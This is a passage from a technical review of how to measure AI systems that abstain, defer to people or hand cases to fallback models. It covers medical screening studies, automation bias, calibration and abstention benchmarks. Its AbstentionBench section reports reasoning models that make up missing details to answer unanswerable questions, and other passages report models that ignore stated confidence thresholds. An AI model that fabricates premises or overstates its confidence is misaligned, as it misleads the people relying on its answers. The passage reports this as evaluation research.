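| Referral, less automation | 91.8% | 92.6% | 44.5% |

In the main setting, the AI and radiologists together did better than a radiologist alone on both measures, even though the AI alone did worse. This was possible because the AI outperformed radiologists on the exams it was confident about, and radiologists read the rest. A hospital that judged the AI only by its overall accuracy would have rejected a useful system.

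However, this was a simulation. Leibig and colleagues combined the AI's output with decisions that radiologists had already made without it, and assumed that radiologists would accept every confident call. In practice, a radiologist might dismiss a correct warning, which would reduce the gain, or correct a wrong one, which would increase it. The company Vara funded the study and took part in collecting and analysing the data.

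### CoDoC

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) added a separate deferral step, called CoDoC, to existing diagnostic systems. CoDoC needs only the diagnostic system's confidence score, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product it can't modify. *Nature Medicine* published the study, by Google and its partners, in 2023 under the title *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*.

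CoDoC learns from past cases for which the score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis are known. At each score, it estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right, with an adjustable weight on missed disease and false alarms. It defers to the clinician in the score ranges where the clinician has the advantage. Smoothing the estimates across neighbouring scores keeps a few unusual cases from setting the thresholds. This smoothing helped most when there was little data.

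The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. The counts in the table follow from the published sensitivities and specificities.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found per 1,000 women | False alarms per 1,000 women | Human reads per case |
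|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 10.8 | 38 | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 10.4 | 60 | 0 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 10.9 | 31 | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, deferring to one reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 10.3 | 34 | 0.15 |

An AI that deferred some exams to double reading found as many cancers as double reading every exam, with fewer false alarms and a third of the work. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in false alarms, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

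The version that defers to one reader is harder to judge. Dvijotham and colleagues describe it as more accurate than double reading, but it found 64.4% of cancers, while double reading found 67.6%. Per 10,000 women, it found about five fewer cancers and raised 40 fewer false alarms, so it isn't a clear improvement in accuracy. It also required far less of radiologists' time, so a programme with very few radiologists might accept the trade-off.

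Another setting has a similar problem. It raised sensitivity to 71.0% with specificity described as "non-inferior", although specificity fell from 96.1% to 95.1%. Per 2,000 women, the system found about one more cancer and raised 20 more false alarms. The non-inferiority test allowed specificity to drop by up to five percentage points, which would let false alarms more than double.

#### Two systems that deferral couldn't improve

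Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays from 23,954 people screened for tuberculosis in Bangladesh. The X-rays determine who needs a more expensive sputum test. For three of five commercial AI systems, deferring some cases to a radiologist raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points with no significant loss of sensitivity. With each system, the radiologist had to read roughly one in every three or four cases.

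Deferral didn't help the other two systems, which were the most accurate. To find out whether a better rule might have worked, the researchers allowed up to ten separate deferral ranges and chose them on the test cases, which tends to overstate the benefit of deferral. Performance still barely improved. The radiologists weren't enough better than the AI at any level of confidence, so sending them more cases would have added work for almost no gain.

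CoDoC's results also come from simulations, which assume that clinicians would make the same decisions on escalated cases as they did before the AI was introduced.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand to study how Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease worked in practice. Before the AI was introduced, nurses assessed retinal photographs and sent them to an eye specialist for review. The system could give a result immediately, but only if the photograph was good enough.

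The deployed system reportedly rejected about a fifth of images. By contrast, IDx-DR gave a result for 96% of patients in its trial, where staff could retake photographs. Beede says in NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* that social and environmental factors affected the model's performance, the nurses' work and the patients' experience.

Rejecting a poor photograph is sensible if the alternative is a guess, but each rejection means that the nurse must take another photograph or arrange a referral, and the patient must wait or travel again. A laboratory test that excluded ungradable images would not count these burdens. When the system worked well, it could make capable staff even better. Beede described a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

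A later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured the system's accuracy in a national screening programme. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, and 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) received a referral. Specialists reviewed every image as a safety measure, so the accuracy figure doesn't depend on which images the AI passed on.

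The referral rate combines patients with signs of disease, patients with ungradable images and patients with poor eyesight. An eye hospital would need a separate number for each group, because better cameras could reduce the number of ungradable images but not the number of patients with signs of disease. It would also need to know how many referred patients attended their appointments, since only those patients benefit from the referral.

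### How a deferral changes human decisions

Simulations usually assume that people decide a deferred case just as they would without AI. Bondi and colleagues tested this with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. A model sorted the photographs by whether they showed an animal and deferred about 1% of them to people. It was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept but only 57.7% of those it deferred.

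The researchers showed 80 deferred photographs to 198 people recruited online and varied the information they gave about the AI. They chose the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half.

| Information shown | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the AI | 58.4% right |
| Only that the AI had deferred | 61.9% right |
| Only the AI's prediction, on photographs it got wrong | 41.9% right |

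Telling people that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. Bondi and colleagues suggest that participants expected a hard photograph and concentrated more. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy overall. It raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the prediction was right but lowered it by 8.7 points when the prediction was wrong, because people were more easily swayed on photographs they also found difficult.

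People's accuracy on the deferred photographs was also far below the 96% that individual volunteers had achieved on the wider collection. When participants didn't see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. On the mix of photographs that the model actually deferred, they would have been right about 60% of the time, barely better than the model's 58%. The online participants may have been less skilled than the regular volunteers, but average accuracy over all cases can still be a very poor guide to accuracy on the deferred ones.

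#### Clinicians who knew that the AI had deferred

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a less welcome effect when they gave 259 doctors and other clinicians written cases based on real patients hospitalized with severe breathing problems. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none.

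An AI gave a separate score for each condition. One group saw all the scores. For the other group, the researchers hid every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and showed a message saying that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers the treatment decisions for which the AI's prediction was hidden from the second group.

| | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unnecessary treatments given |
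|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the bad predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent, or paid more attention to the conditions that had a visible score.

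The rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Clinicians did the cases without AI first, so fatigue could explain part of the difference. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who hadn't used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests training might help, though the experienced group also contained more physicians and the study was too small to compare the groups formally.

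The two experiments are compatible. In the Serengeti study, people made one decision per photograph and the AI either deferred or didn't. In the hospital study, the AI gave part of its advice and withheld the rest, so people may have read meaning into what was missing. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their result would hold for other tasks and people, so a deployer has to test the message on its own staff.

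Even a modest drop in reviewers' accuracy can affect the whole system. If the reviewers in the 91% example became seven points less accurate on escalated cases, as the clinicians appeared to, system accuracy would fall to 89.6%.

### Fallback models

An AI system can also pass a case to another AI, called a fallback model, when the first model doesn't give a usable response, for example because it refuses, crashes or has too many requests. A case that would have ended in an abstention or been dropped then gets a right or wrong answer from the fallback model, and the user may see only a normal answer.

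This affects some of the leading scores on AA-Omniscience. The three most accurate entries on Artificial Analysis's October 2026 leaderboard are versions of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, all labeled "Default Fallback". An older entry on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard includes the name of the fallback model, listing "Claude Fable 5" with an "Opus 4.8 Fallback". Neither leaderboard shows what triggers the fallback or how many questions it handled.

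The score therefore measures the combination, and readers can't tell how much of it comes from the model in the title. Suppose the fallback answered 10% of the questions for Fable 5.1 and got half of them right. Then 5 points of the published 68% accuracy would come from the fallback and 63 from Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 would have been right on 70% of the questions it answered itself (63 out of 90), but on only 63% of the whole test without help. If the fallback had handled only 1% of the questions, it could have contributed at most one point.

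The fallback could also account for some of the wrong answers. If many of them came from an older model after Fable 5.1 had declined to respond, Fable 5.1's 69% hallucination rate would partly reflect the older model's errors.

The combined accuracy, 68%, is the useful figure for someone who buys the service with the same fallback switched on. Readers who want to know how much Fable 5.1 knows, or who plan to run it without a fallback, need the two models' results separately. The chain of AI judges that Jung and colleagues tested is easier to interpret because they state the order of the models and the confidence score that triggers each handover.

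### Errors that nobody checks

Measuring a whole system's accuracy requires knowing the right answer to every case, but organizations often learn it for only some. A bank finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A related problem in medicine, verification bias, occurs when a test result influences whether a patient gets the further examination that would show whether the result was right.

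The table shows how large the distortion can be when an AI screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. Doctors examine everyone the AI flags but only a random tenth of those it clears.

| | All patients | Patients whom doctors examine |
|---|---|---|
| Disease, flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Disease, cleared | 20 | 2 |
| No disease, flagged | 90 | 90 |
| No disease, cleared | 810 | 81 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 98% |
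| Specificity | 90% | 47% |

The AI misses a fifth of the sick patients, but it appears to miss almost none because doctors examine only a tenth of the patients it clears. Since doctors choose that tenth at random, an evaluator can correct the figures by counting each of those patients ten times. This correction would fail if doctors examined only the cleared patients who came back with symptoms.

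Escalation creates the same problem. Reviewers examine the cases the AI passes on, so they are least likely to find the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

The two breast-screening studies counted different sets of cancers, which probably explains much of the gap between their results. Leibig and colleagues included only cancers that screening had found, so double reading had a sensitivity of 100% by definition and no combination could beat it. If both radiologists had missed a cancer, an AI's measured sensitivity was the same whether or not it found that cancer. The English data included cancers that appeared within 39 months, and double reading had a sensitivity of 67.6%. That figure may understate how well double reading performed, since some of the later cancers wouldn't have been visible at screening.

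Missing checks can also make an AI look worse than it is. *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* reports on software in routine use at clinics in Yichang, China. Doctors confirmed tuberculosis in only 1.7% of the patients it flagged. Many of the others had no further tests, so nobody knows how many of them had the disease. The researchers think the true percentage is almost certainly higher.

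### Estimating the effect of deferral

The way to tell whether escalation helps is to compare what happened to each escalated case with what would have happened if the AI had answered it. Comparing accuracy on escalated and answered cases doesn't show this, even when every outcome is known. Reviewers who are right on 75% of the escalated cases look worse than an AI that is right on 95% of the others, but the reviewers had the harder cases.

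In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) apply causal inference to this question and distinguish two situations.

In the first, the evaluator has both the human decision and the AI's hidden answer for every deferred case. The effect of deferral on a case is +1 if only the human was right, −1 if only the AI was right and 0 otherwise. If only the human was right on 50 of 200 deferred cases and only the AI on 10, deferral raised accuracy on those cases by (50 − 10)/200, or 20 percentage points, which matches the rise from 55% to 75% in the earlier example. Storing the hidden answers takes little effort, so an operator who plans ahead can usually make this calculation.

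In the second, only the human decision is available for deferred cases. Palomba and colleagues then use a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below the confidence threshold. Suppose an AI answers when its confidence is at least 0.80. Cases at 0.79 and 0.81 should be almost equally difficult, but a person decides the first and the AI decides the second. If accuracy is 90% just below the threshold and 84% just above it, deferral improves accuracy on borderline cases by about six percentage points.

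This estimate assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold, for instance that staff don't give extra attention to cases just above it. It also applies only near the threshold, so it can't show whether people are better than the AI on cases with a confidence of 0.30, which may be too hard for both.

Both methods have an advantage over the medical simulations if the human decisions come from the live system. The reviewers then know that the AI has deferred, so the estimate includes any extra care or false reassurance that results.

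### Counting what happens to each case

An operator can fully account for a deployment by recording six outcomes. The table extends the earlier example to 1,000 cases, with invented figures for delay and working time.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Resolved correctly | 760 by the AI and 150 by reviewers |
| Resolved wrongly | 40 by the AI and 35 by reviewers |
| Unresolved | 15 escalated cases without a decision |
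| Delay | Typically two days for an escalated case, three weeks at worst |
| Reviewer load | 200 cases, or 40 hours at 12 minutes each |
| Errors that should have been escalated | 40 |

The last row counts the AI's wrong answers that the reviewers would have got right. The second row also includes these cases. In this example, they are all 40 of the AI's errors, because the reviewers would have made no mistakes on the cases the AI answered. To estimate the number in practice, an operator has to send reviewers a random sample of answered cases without showing them the AI's answers. A sample of 100 would contain about five of these errors.

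Delays and reviewer workload affect accuracy as well as cost. A patient's disease can progress during a three-week wait, and reviewers with too many cases may rush. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that screening programmes already lack radiologists and expect more work as they invite more age groups. A system that escalates 20% of cases may therefore work well in a trial but badly in a clinic with enough staff to review only 10%.

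These figures depend on the reviewers, so they describe one deployment and can't rank models in general. A hospital with experienced specialists might get 90% of the escalated cases right instead of 75%, which would raise system accuracy from 91% to 94% with the same AI. Model developers can't measure reviewer accuracy for each customer, but they can publish separate results for answered and escalated cases and let each customer test its own reviewers on the cases they would receive.

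## Whether systems abstain on the cases they would get wrong

All five views depend on a factual question, which is whether systems abstain on the cases they would get wrong. If a system mostly withholds wrong answers, its abstentions prevent mistakes and deserve some credit. Abstaining only reduces the number of cases tested if the system withholds right and wrong answers alike. A hospital that sends its AI's abstentions to specialists wastes their time if the AI would have got most of those cases right.

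Suppose a system would get 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong if it answered them all, but it abstains on 30.

| How it chooses the 30 | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 12 | 18 | 40% | 28% |
| Mostly errors | 25 | 5 | 21% | 15% |
| Only errors | 30 | 0 | 14% | 10% |

Random abstention leaves selective risk at 40%, the same as if the system answered everything. But it lowers generalized risk from 40% to 28%, so a falling hallucination rate is not evidence that a system abstains on the questions it would get wrong.

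A better measure is the precision of abstentions, the share of abstained cases that the system would have got wrong. In the second row it is 25 out of 30, or 83%. That figure means little without the error rate when the system answers everything, here 40%, which is the precision that random abstention would have on average. If the system would get 83% of all questions wrong, a precision of 83% would be no better than abstaining at random.

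### Forced answers

An evaluator can measure precision directly by running the test normally, repeating each abstained question with an instruction to give a best guess, and grading the guesses. If a separate filter decides which answers to release, the evaluator only has to save and grade the withheld answers.

Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA with and without an instruction to guess. Their results allow a rough version of this calculation, if we assume that the instruction didn't change the answers GPT-5-mini was already giving.

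| Share of all questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answered when told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% |
| Answered without the instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% |
| Withheld without the instruction (difference) | 5.8% | 55.9% |

About 91% of the answers GPT-5-mini withheld on SimpleQA would have been wrong (55.9 out of 61.7). If it had abstained at random, the figure would have been 78%, because SimpleQA is so hard that the model gets most answers wrong. GPT-5-mini withheld 73% of its would-be wrong answers and 27% of its would-be right ones, so its abstentions did track its errors, but the 91% figure alone overstates how well they did so.

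Models sometimes fail to answer even when told they must. Terven and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to give its best short answer "even if uncertain" and not to abstain, but it still gave no usable answer to 216 of 2,000 TriviaQA questions (11%) and 151 of 500 NQ-Open questions (30%). As with dropped cases, an evaluator can put bounds on precision by counting all such cases first as errors and then as right answers. Counting them as errors is probably closer to the truth, since a model that can't produce an answer when told to is unlikely to have had a good one.

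The instruction to answer can also change how a model answers, and a single forced answer may be correct by luck. Asking several times reduces the effect of luck. The effect of the instruction is harder to remove, but an evaluator can check for it by giving the same instruction on questions the model had already answered and counting how many answers change.

### Abstentions as missing data

People outside a company sometimes can't make its system answer when it abstains. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a company whose image classifier may abstain in the free version but always answers in the paid one. A customer who has only tried the free versions of two such products wants to know which paid version is better.

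A system's counterfactual score is the average score it would have had if it hadn't been allowed to abstain. One method estimates this score by treating each abstention as a missing result and using similar cases that the system answered.

Suppose a test has 100 easy and 100 hard cases. The system answers 90 of the easy ones and gets 81 right, and answers 20 of the hard ones and gets 8 right. It is right on 89 of its 110 answers, or 81%. But it answers only a fifth of the hard cases, so each hard answer has to stand for five cases:

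(81/0.9 + 8/0.2) / 200 = (90 + 40) / 200 = 65%

The system would therefore have been right on about 65% of the full test. In practice, cases don't come sorted into two neat groups, so Choe and colleagues estimate two quantities for each case x from its features: the score m(x) that the system would be expected to get, and the probability p(x) that it answers. Their estimate is the average over all cases of:

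m(x) + (a / p(x)) × (s − m(x))

In this formula, a is 1 if the system answered and 0 if it abstained, and s is its actual score on an answered case. The second term corrects errors in the first. Suppose the evaluator had wrongly estimated accuracy on hard cases at 60%. The first term alone would then average 75%. The 20 answered hard cases include 8 right answers instead of the expected 12, a shortfall of 4. Dividing that shortfall by 0.2, the probability of answering a hard case, gives 20, which brings the estimate back to 65%. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because a good estimate of either the expected accuracy or the probability of answering can make up for a poor estimate of the other.

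#### The two assumptions

The method requires scores to be missing at random, meaning that among cases with the same features, whether the system abstains is unrelated to whether it would have been right. Choe and colleagues prove that this holds if the test cases are independent of the training data, because the system abstains without access to the right answers.

The other assumption, positivity, is more demanding. The system must have at least a small chance of answering every case. If it always abstains on a certain kind of case, its hidden answers there could be arbitrarily bad, and data on other cases would not show it. A fixed confidence threshold breaks this assumption because the system never answers cases below the threshold. Choe and colleagues suggest that safety-critical uses may need a policy requiring systems to answer a few randomly chosen cases on which they would otherwise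 abstain.

Language models often choose words partly at random, so a model may abstain on a question in 97 of 100 attempts and answer it in the other three. This seems to satisfy positivity, but it can break the first assumption, because the proof treats the hidden answer to each case as fixed and a language model's answer varies between attempts. The model may have answered only in the three attempts where it happened to recall the fact, and treating those as typical would overstate its accuracy on the other 97. Forcing the model to answer, where an evaluator can do so, gives better evidence.

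#### A simulated comparison

Choe and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the hidden answers. Both classifiers abstained on the cases nearest their own decision boundaries.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 55% | 62% |
| Accuracy when answering | 86% | 81% |
| Accuracy if it answered everything | 86% | 74% |
| Accuracy on abstained cases (calculated) | 86% | 63% |

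Classifier A abstained on 45% of cases without becoming more accurate on the rest. Its remaining errors came from labels that the researchers had scrambled at random, which no system could have predicted, so it was as accurate near the boundary as far from it. Classifier B's abstentions removed errors, but it would have been right on most of the cases it skipped. The first two rows alone understate A's lead by more than half.

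With flexible prediction models, the 95% confidence intervals for the gap between A and B missed the true value in the expected 5% of 1,000 trials. With simple linear models, they missed it in every trial, because neither linear model could describe where the classifiers abstained. An evaluator using the method on a real system doesn't know the true value, so a wrong choice of model could go unnoticed.

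### Calibration error on answered cases

Abstention can also make a system's confidence look more trustworthy than it is. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the cases into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

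Here n_b is the number of cases in group b and N is the total. Suppose a system gives 60 cases a confidence of 0.9 and gets 54 right, and gives 40 cases a confidence of 0.6 and gets 16 right.

| Confidence | Cases | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of cases × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 16 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

The ECE over all 100 cases is 0.08. If the system abstains below 0.7 and the evaluator leaves out the abstained cases, only the first row remains and the ECE is zero, which indicates perfect calibration. That published figure would be correct for the answers users receive, but an operator who relied on it and lowered the threshold to 0.5 would expect 60% accuracy on the extra 40 answers and get 40%.

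Leaving out abstentions can also make calibration look worse. If the system had got 48 of the first group right and 24 of the second, the gaps would be 0.1 and 0. The ECE would be 0.06 over all cases but 0.10 over the answered ones, and the larger figure is the one that matters to users. Ortiz cites work by Fisch and colleagues (2022) showing that systems which abstain can be poorly calibrated on the answers they give. Neither figure can replace the other, because the ECE over answered cases describes the answers in use now, while the ECE over all cases describes what would happen at a new threshold.

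Calculating the full figure requires a confidence score and a graded answer for the abstained cases, so it again depends on forced answers. Terven and colleagues scored confidence on every usable forced answer before applying any threshold. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Qwen3-14B's raw confidence scored 0.31 on TriviaQA and 0.54 on NQ-Open, both worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time.

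### Abstentions on factual questions

Zhang and colleagues, who knew what each original model would have answered, provide the best direct comparison of precision, which they call distinguishing ability. It averaged 84% for models trained with TruthRL and 85% for the original model with a confidence threshold based on semantic entropy, which measures how much ten further responses agree in meaning.

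Their published results also imply each model's error rate without abstention, which is the precision that random abstention would have. The table averages over the three models. (PopQA is another set of factual questions.)

| Question set | Random abstention (calculated) | Threshold on average word probability | Threshold on the model's own verdict | Threshold on semantic entropy | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
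| PopQA | 74% | 75% | 85% | 89% | 89% |
| Natural Questions | 60% | 64% | 77% | 84% | 83% |
| TriviaQA | 31% | 39% | 63% | 81% | 80% |
| All three | 55% | 59% | 75% | 85% | 84% |

The average probability of the words in an answer was almost useless for deciding when to abstain, beating random abstention by four points overall and by about half a point on PopQA. A developer who used it could report that 75% of PopQA abstentions prevented an error, but random abstention would have produced nearly the same figure.

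The two best methods clearly abstain more often on questions the model would get wrong. Their precision was lowest on TriviaQA, but so was the random baseline, and beating it by about 50 points there is more impressive than beating it by 15 on PopQA. The TruthRL models withheld an answer that the original model had right on only about 6% of all questions.

These results cover short factual questions that all have an answer. Agreement among repeated responses works well on such questions because a model that lacks a fact tends to generate a different answer each time. Terven and colleagues point out that agreement can't detect an error that a model makes consistently.

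### Questions without an answer

Some questions call for abstention from any system, however much it knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. Any definite dose would be a guess. Because every definite answer to such a question counts as an error, an evaluator doesn't need to force the system to answer to find out whether it would have been wrong.

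The benchmark combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out essential details. Others ask for an opinion, are unclear about what the user wants, or concern events after the model's training. The datasets also include answerable questions, so a model can't do well by abstaining on everything. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models and used a small language model to judge whether each response was an abstention. Its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

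When the models abstained, they were usually right to, but their main failure was answering when they should have abstained. The share of unanswerable questions on which they abstained, called recall, ranged from nearly all in one dataset of known unknowns to almost none in MediQ, a medical dataset. Among Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on average recall.

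#### The effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where this training improves accuracy most. For those subjects, the researchers took questions from standard benchmarks and deleted information needed to solve them. The reasoning models often made up the missing information and used it to reach an answer.

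Giving one of the models, s1.1, more room to reason made it more accurate on answerable questions but left its abstention unchanged or worse. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The researchers suggest that the cause is training that rewards definite, correct answers but doesn't reward recognizing that a question has no answer.

The reasoning text contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models hold internal information about whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. If so, the problem is partly that models don't act on their doubt by abstaining, and better training could fix that without teaching them anything new. A system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more needless abstentions.

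The claim that reasoning training harms abstention rests mainly on two pairs of models, all now old. The effect probably depends on the training recipe. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, o4-mini abstained on 1% of SimpleQA questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52%. SimpleQA has no unanswerable questions, so those figures don't show that the newer model would notice when a question leaves out a necessary weight or contains a false premise.

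### Self-assessment before answering

A system that escalates hard cases would save time if it could recognize them before trying to solve them. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models to choose between solving a question and delegating it to a stronger system. To measure each model's actual ability, they had it attempt every question five times. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were.

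Without training, the models tended to overestimate what they could solve. The researchers scored the choices by macro F1, which gives equal weight to performance on solvable and unsolvable questions. Random choices would score 0.5 if the two kinds were equally common.

| Model | Mathematics, untrained | Mathematics, trained | Science, untrained | Science, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
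| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

Reinforcement learning rewarded the model whenever its choice matched its measured ability. This training produced large gains in mathematics and smaller gains in science, where even the trained models remained unreliable.

Training models only to imitate the correct label often destroyed their ability to solve problems. On average, these models kept only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science, while the reinforcement-learning models kept about 100%. Yang and colleagues therefore measured each model's ability again after training. Scoring a damaged model against its old ability would have been misleading, because it might now need to delegate questions it could once solve.

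#### A matching answer rate

A model can delegate the right number of questions and still choose the wrong ones. After training on explanations written by a stronger model, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions, and it could in fact solve 81.8%. Only 79.0% of its choices were correct. Those three figures determine the full breakdown, here per 1,000 questions:

| | Could solve | Couldn't solve |
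|---|---|---|
| Chose to solve | 716 | 108 |
| Delegated | 102 | 74 |

The model delegated 176 questions, 102 of which it could have solved. Its abstentions had a precision of 42%, better than the 18% expected from abstaining at random, but it attempted most of the questions it couldn't solve. It chose correctly between attempting and delegating 790 times, and would have done so 818 times by attempting everything. The reinforcement-learning version of the same model chose correctly 87.8% of the time. An evaluator who checked only whether the abstention rate matched the error rate would have missed the difference.

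### Self-verification after answering

A model can instead answer first and then judge its own answer. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this on five small open models. Each model chose an answer to a multiple-choice question and was then asked whether that answer was correct. The probability it gave to "True" was used as its confidence score.

Self-verification worked well for some models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, ranking answers by self-verification instead of average word probability raised the chance that a right answer outranked a wrong one (AUROC) from 0.56 to 0.89. Random ranking would score 0.5, so average word probability was a weak baseline.

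The check was much less reliable on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. The same Qwen model improved only from 0.59 to 0.67, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B fell from 0.61 to 0.49. TinyLlama fell to 0.36, so its wrong answers usually received higher scores than its right ones. With a smaller Qwen model, rewording the check changed it from slightly better than average word probability to clearly worse. Adding up the log-probabilities of the words in an answer, instead of averaging them, was often the better choice on this test, and it doesn't require a second run of the model.

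A plausible explanation is that a model can catch slips in its reasoning by rechecking its answer, but not misconceptions it has learned. Phalod warns that the two tests differ in too many ways to establish this. Either way, good results for self-verification on one kind of question don't justify relying on it for another.

### Responses to stated stakes

Besides abstaining on the right cases, a system should abstain more often when a wrong answer has worse consequences. In the open-rubric experiment by Kalai and colleagues, four leading models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though not enough. Terven and colleagues found almost no change in abstention when they asked Qwen3-14B the same 200 TriviaQA questions at six thresholds, telling it to answer only if its probability of being correct was above the stated figure.

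| Method | Coverage at 60% threshold | Coverage at 95% threshold | Selective risk at 60% | Selective risk at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 78.0% | 75.0% | 44% | 43% |
| Same prompt, after training with a fixed penalty | 46.3% | 43.0% | 32% | 31% |
| Same prompt, after training with a penalty that followed the threshold | 29.8% | 24.5% | 27% | 25% |
| Separate trained filter | 45.7% | 1.3% | 16% | 0% |

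When told to answer only if it was more than 95% sure, the untrained model still answered three quarters of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. On NQ-Open, raising the threshold from 60% to 95% removed 12 of its 118 answers and reduced the number of wrong answers by 8, about the same reduction as withholding answers at random would have achieved.

Training made the model abstain far more at every threshold, but barely made it more responsive to changes in the threshold. Varying the penalty with the stated threshold added little. In the main test, raising the threshold from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by 2.0 points with the varying penalty and 2.2 points with a fixed one.

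The training method may be part of the reason. It compares eight responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the others. If all eight are answers, a higher penalty lowers every score by the same amount and the comparison doesn't change. The model therefore learns about the penalty only from questions that it sometimes answers and sometimes abstains on. Terven and colleagues describe this as a difficulty with the method but don't claim that it explains their results.

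#### The collapse of answer rates

Zhang and colleagues had a related problem with TruthRL, which gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward, r, for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. At r = −1 this threshold is 0%, and the trained models answered nearly everything. At r = −0.9 it is 5%, so a model that judged its chances accurately would abstain only when it had less than a 5% chance of being right. Instead, coverage dropped abruptly at 5%, then hardly changed as the researchers raised the threshold to 50%.

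Coverage sometimes rose with the threshold when it should have fallen. On PopQA, Llama-3.1-8B answered 38% of questions after training at a threshold of 25% and 46% after training at 75%. Zhang and colleagues cite Che and colleagues (2026), who attribute this collapse in the range of answer rates to the training process itself.

#### Differences between the studies

These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because the studies tested different things. Zhang and colleagues never told their models the stakes. They changed the reward during training, so their results show how poorly training controls the answer rate, not how a model responds to an instruction. The other two studies did state the stakes, but under different conditions:

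| | Kalai and colleagues | Terven and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-14B |
| Reasoning before the answer | Default settings | Switched off |
| Stated rule | How answers and abstentions are scored | Minimum probability of being correct |
| Thresholds | 0%, 50%, 75% and 90% | 60% to 95% |
| Questions | SimpleQA | TriviaQA and NQ-Open |

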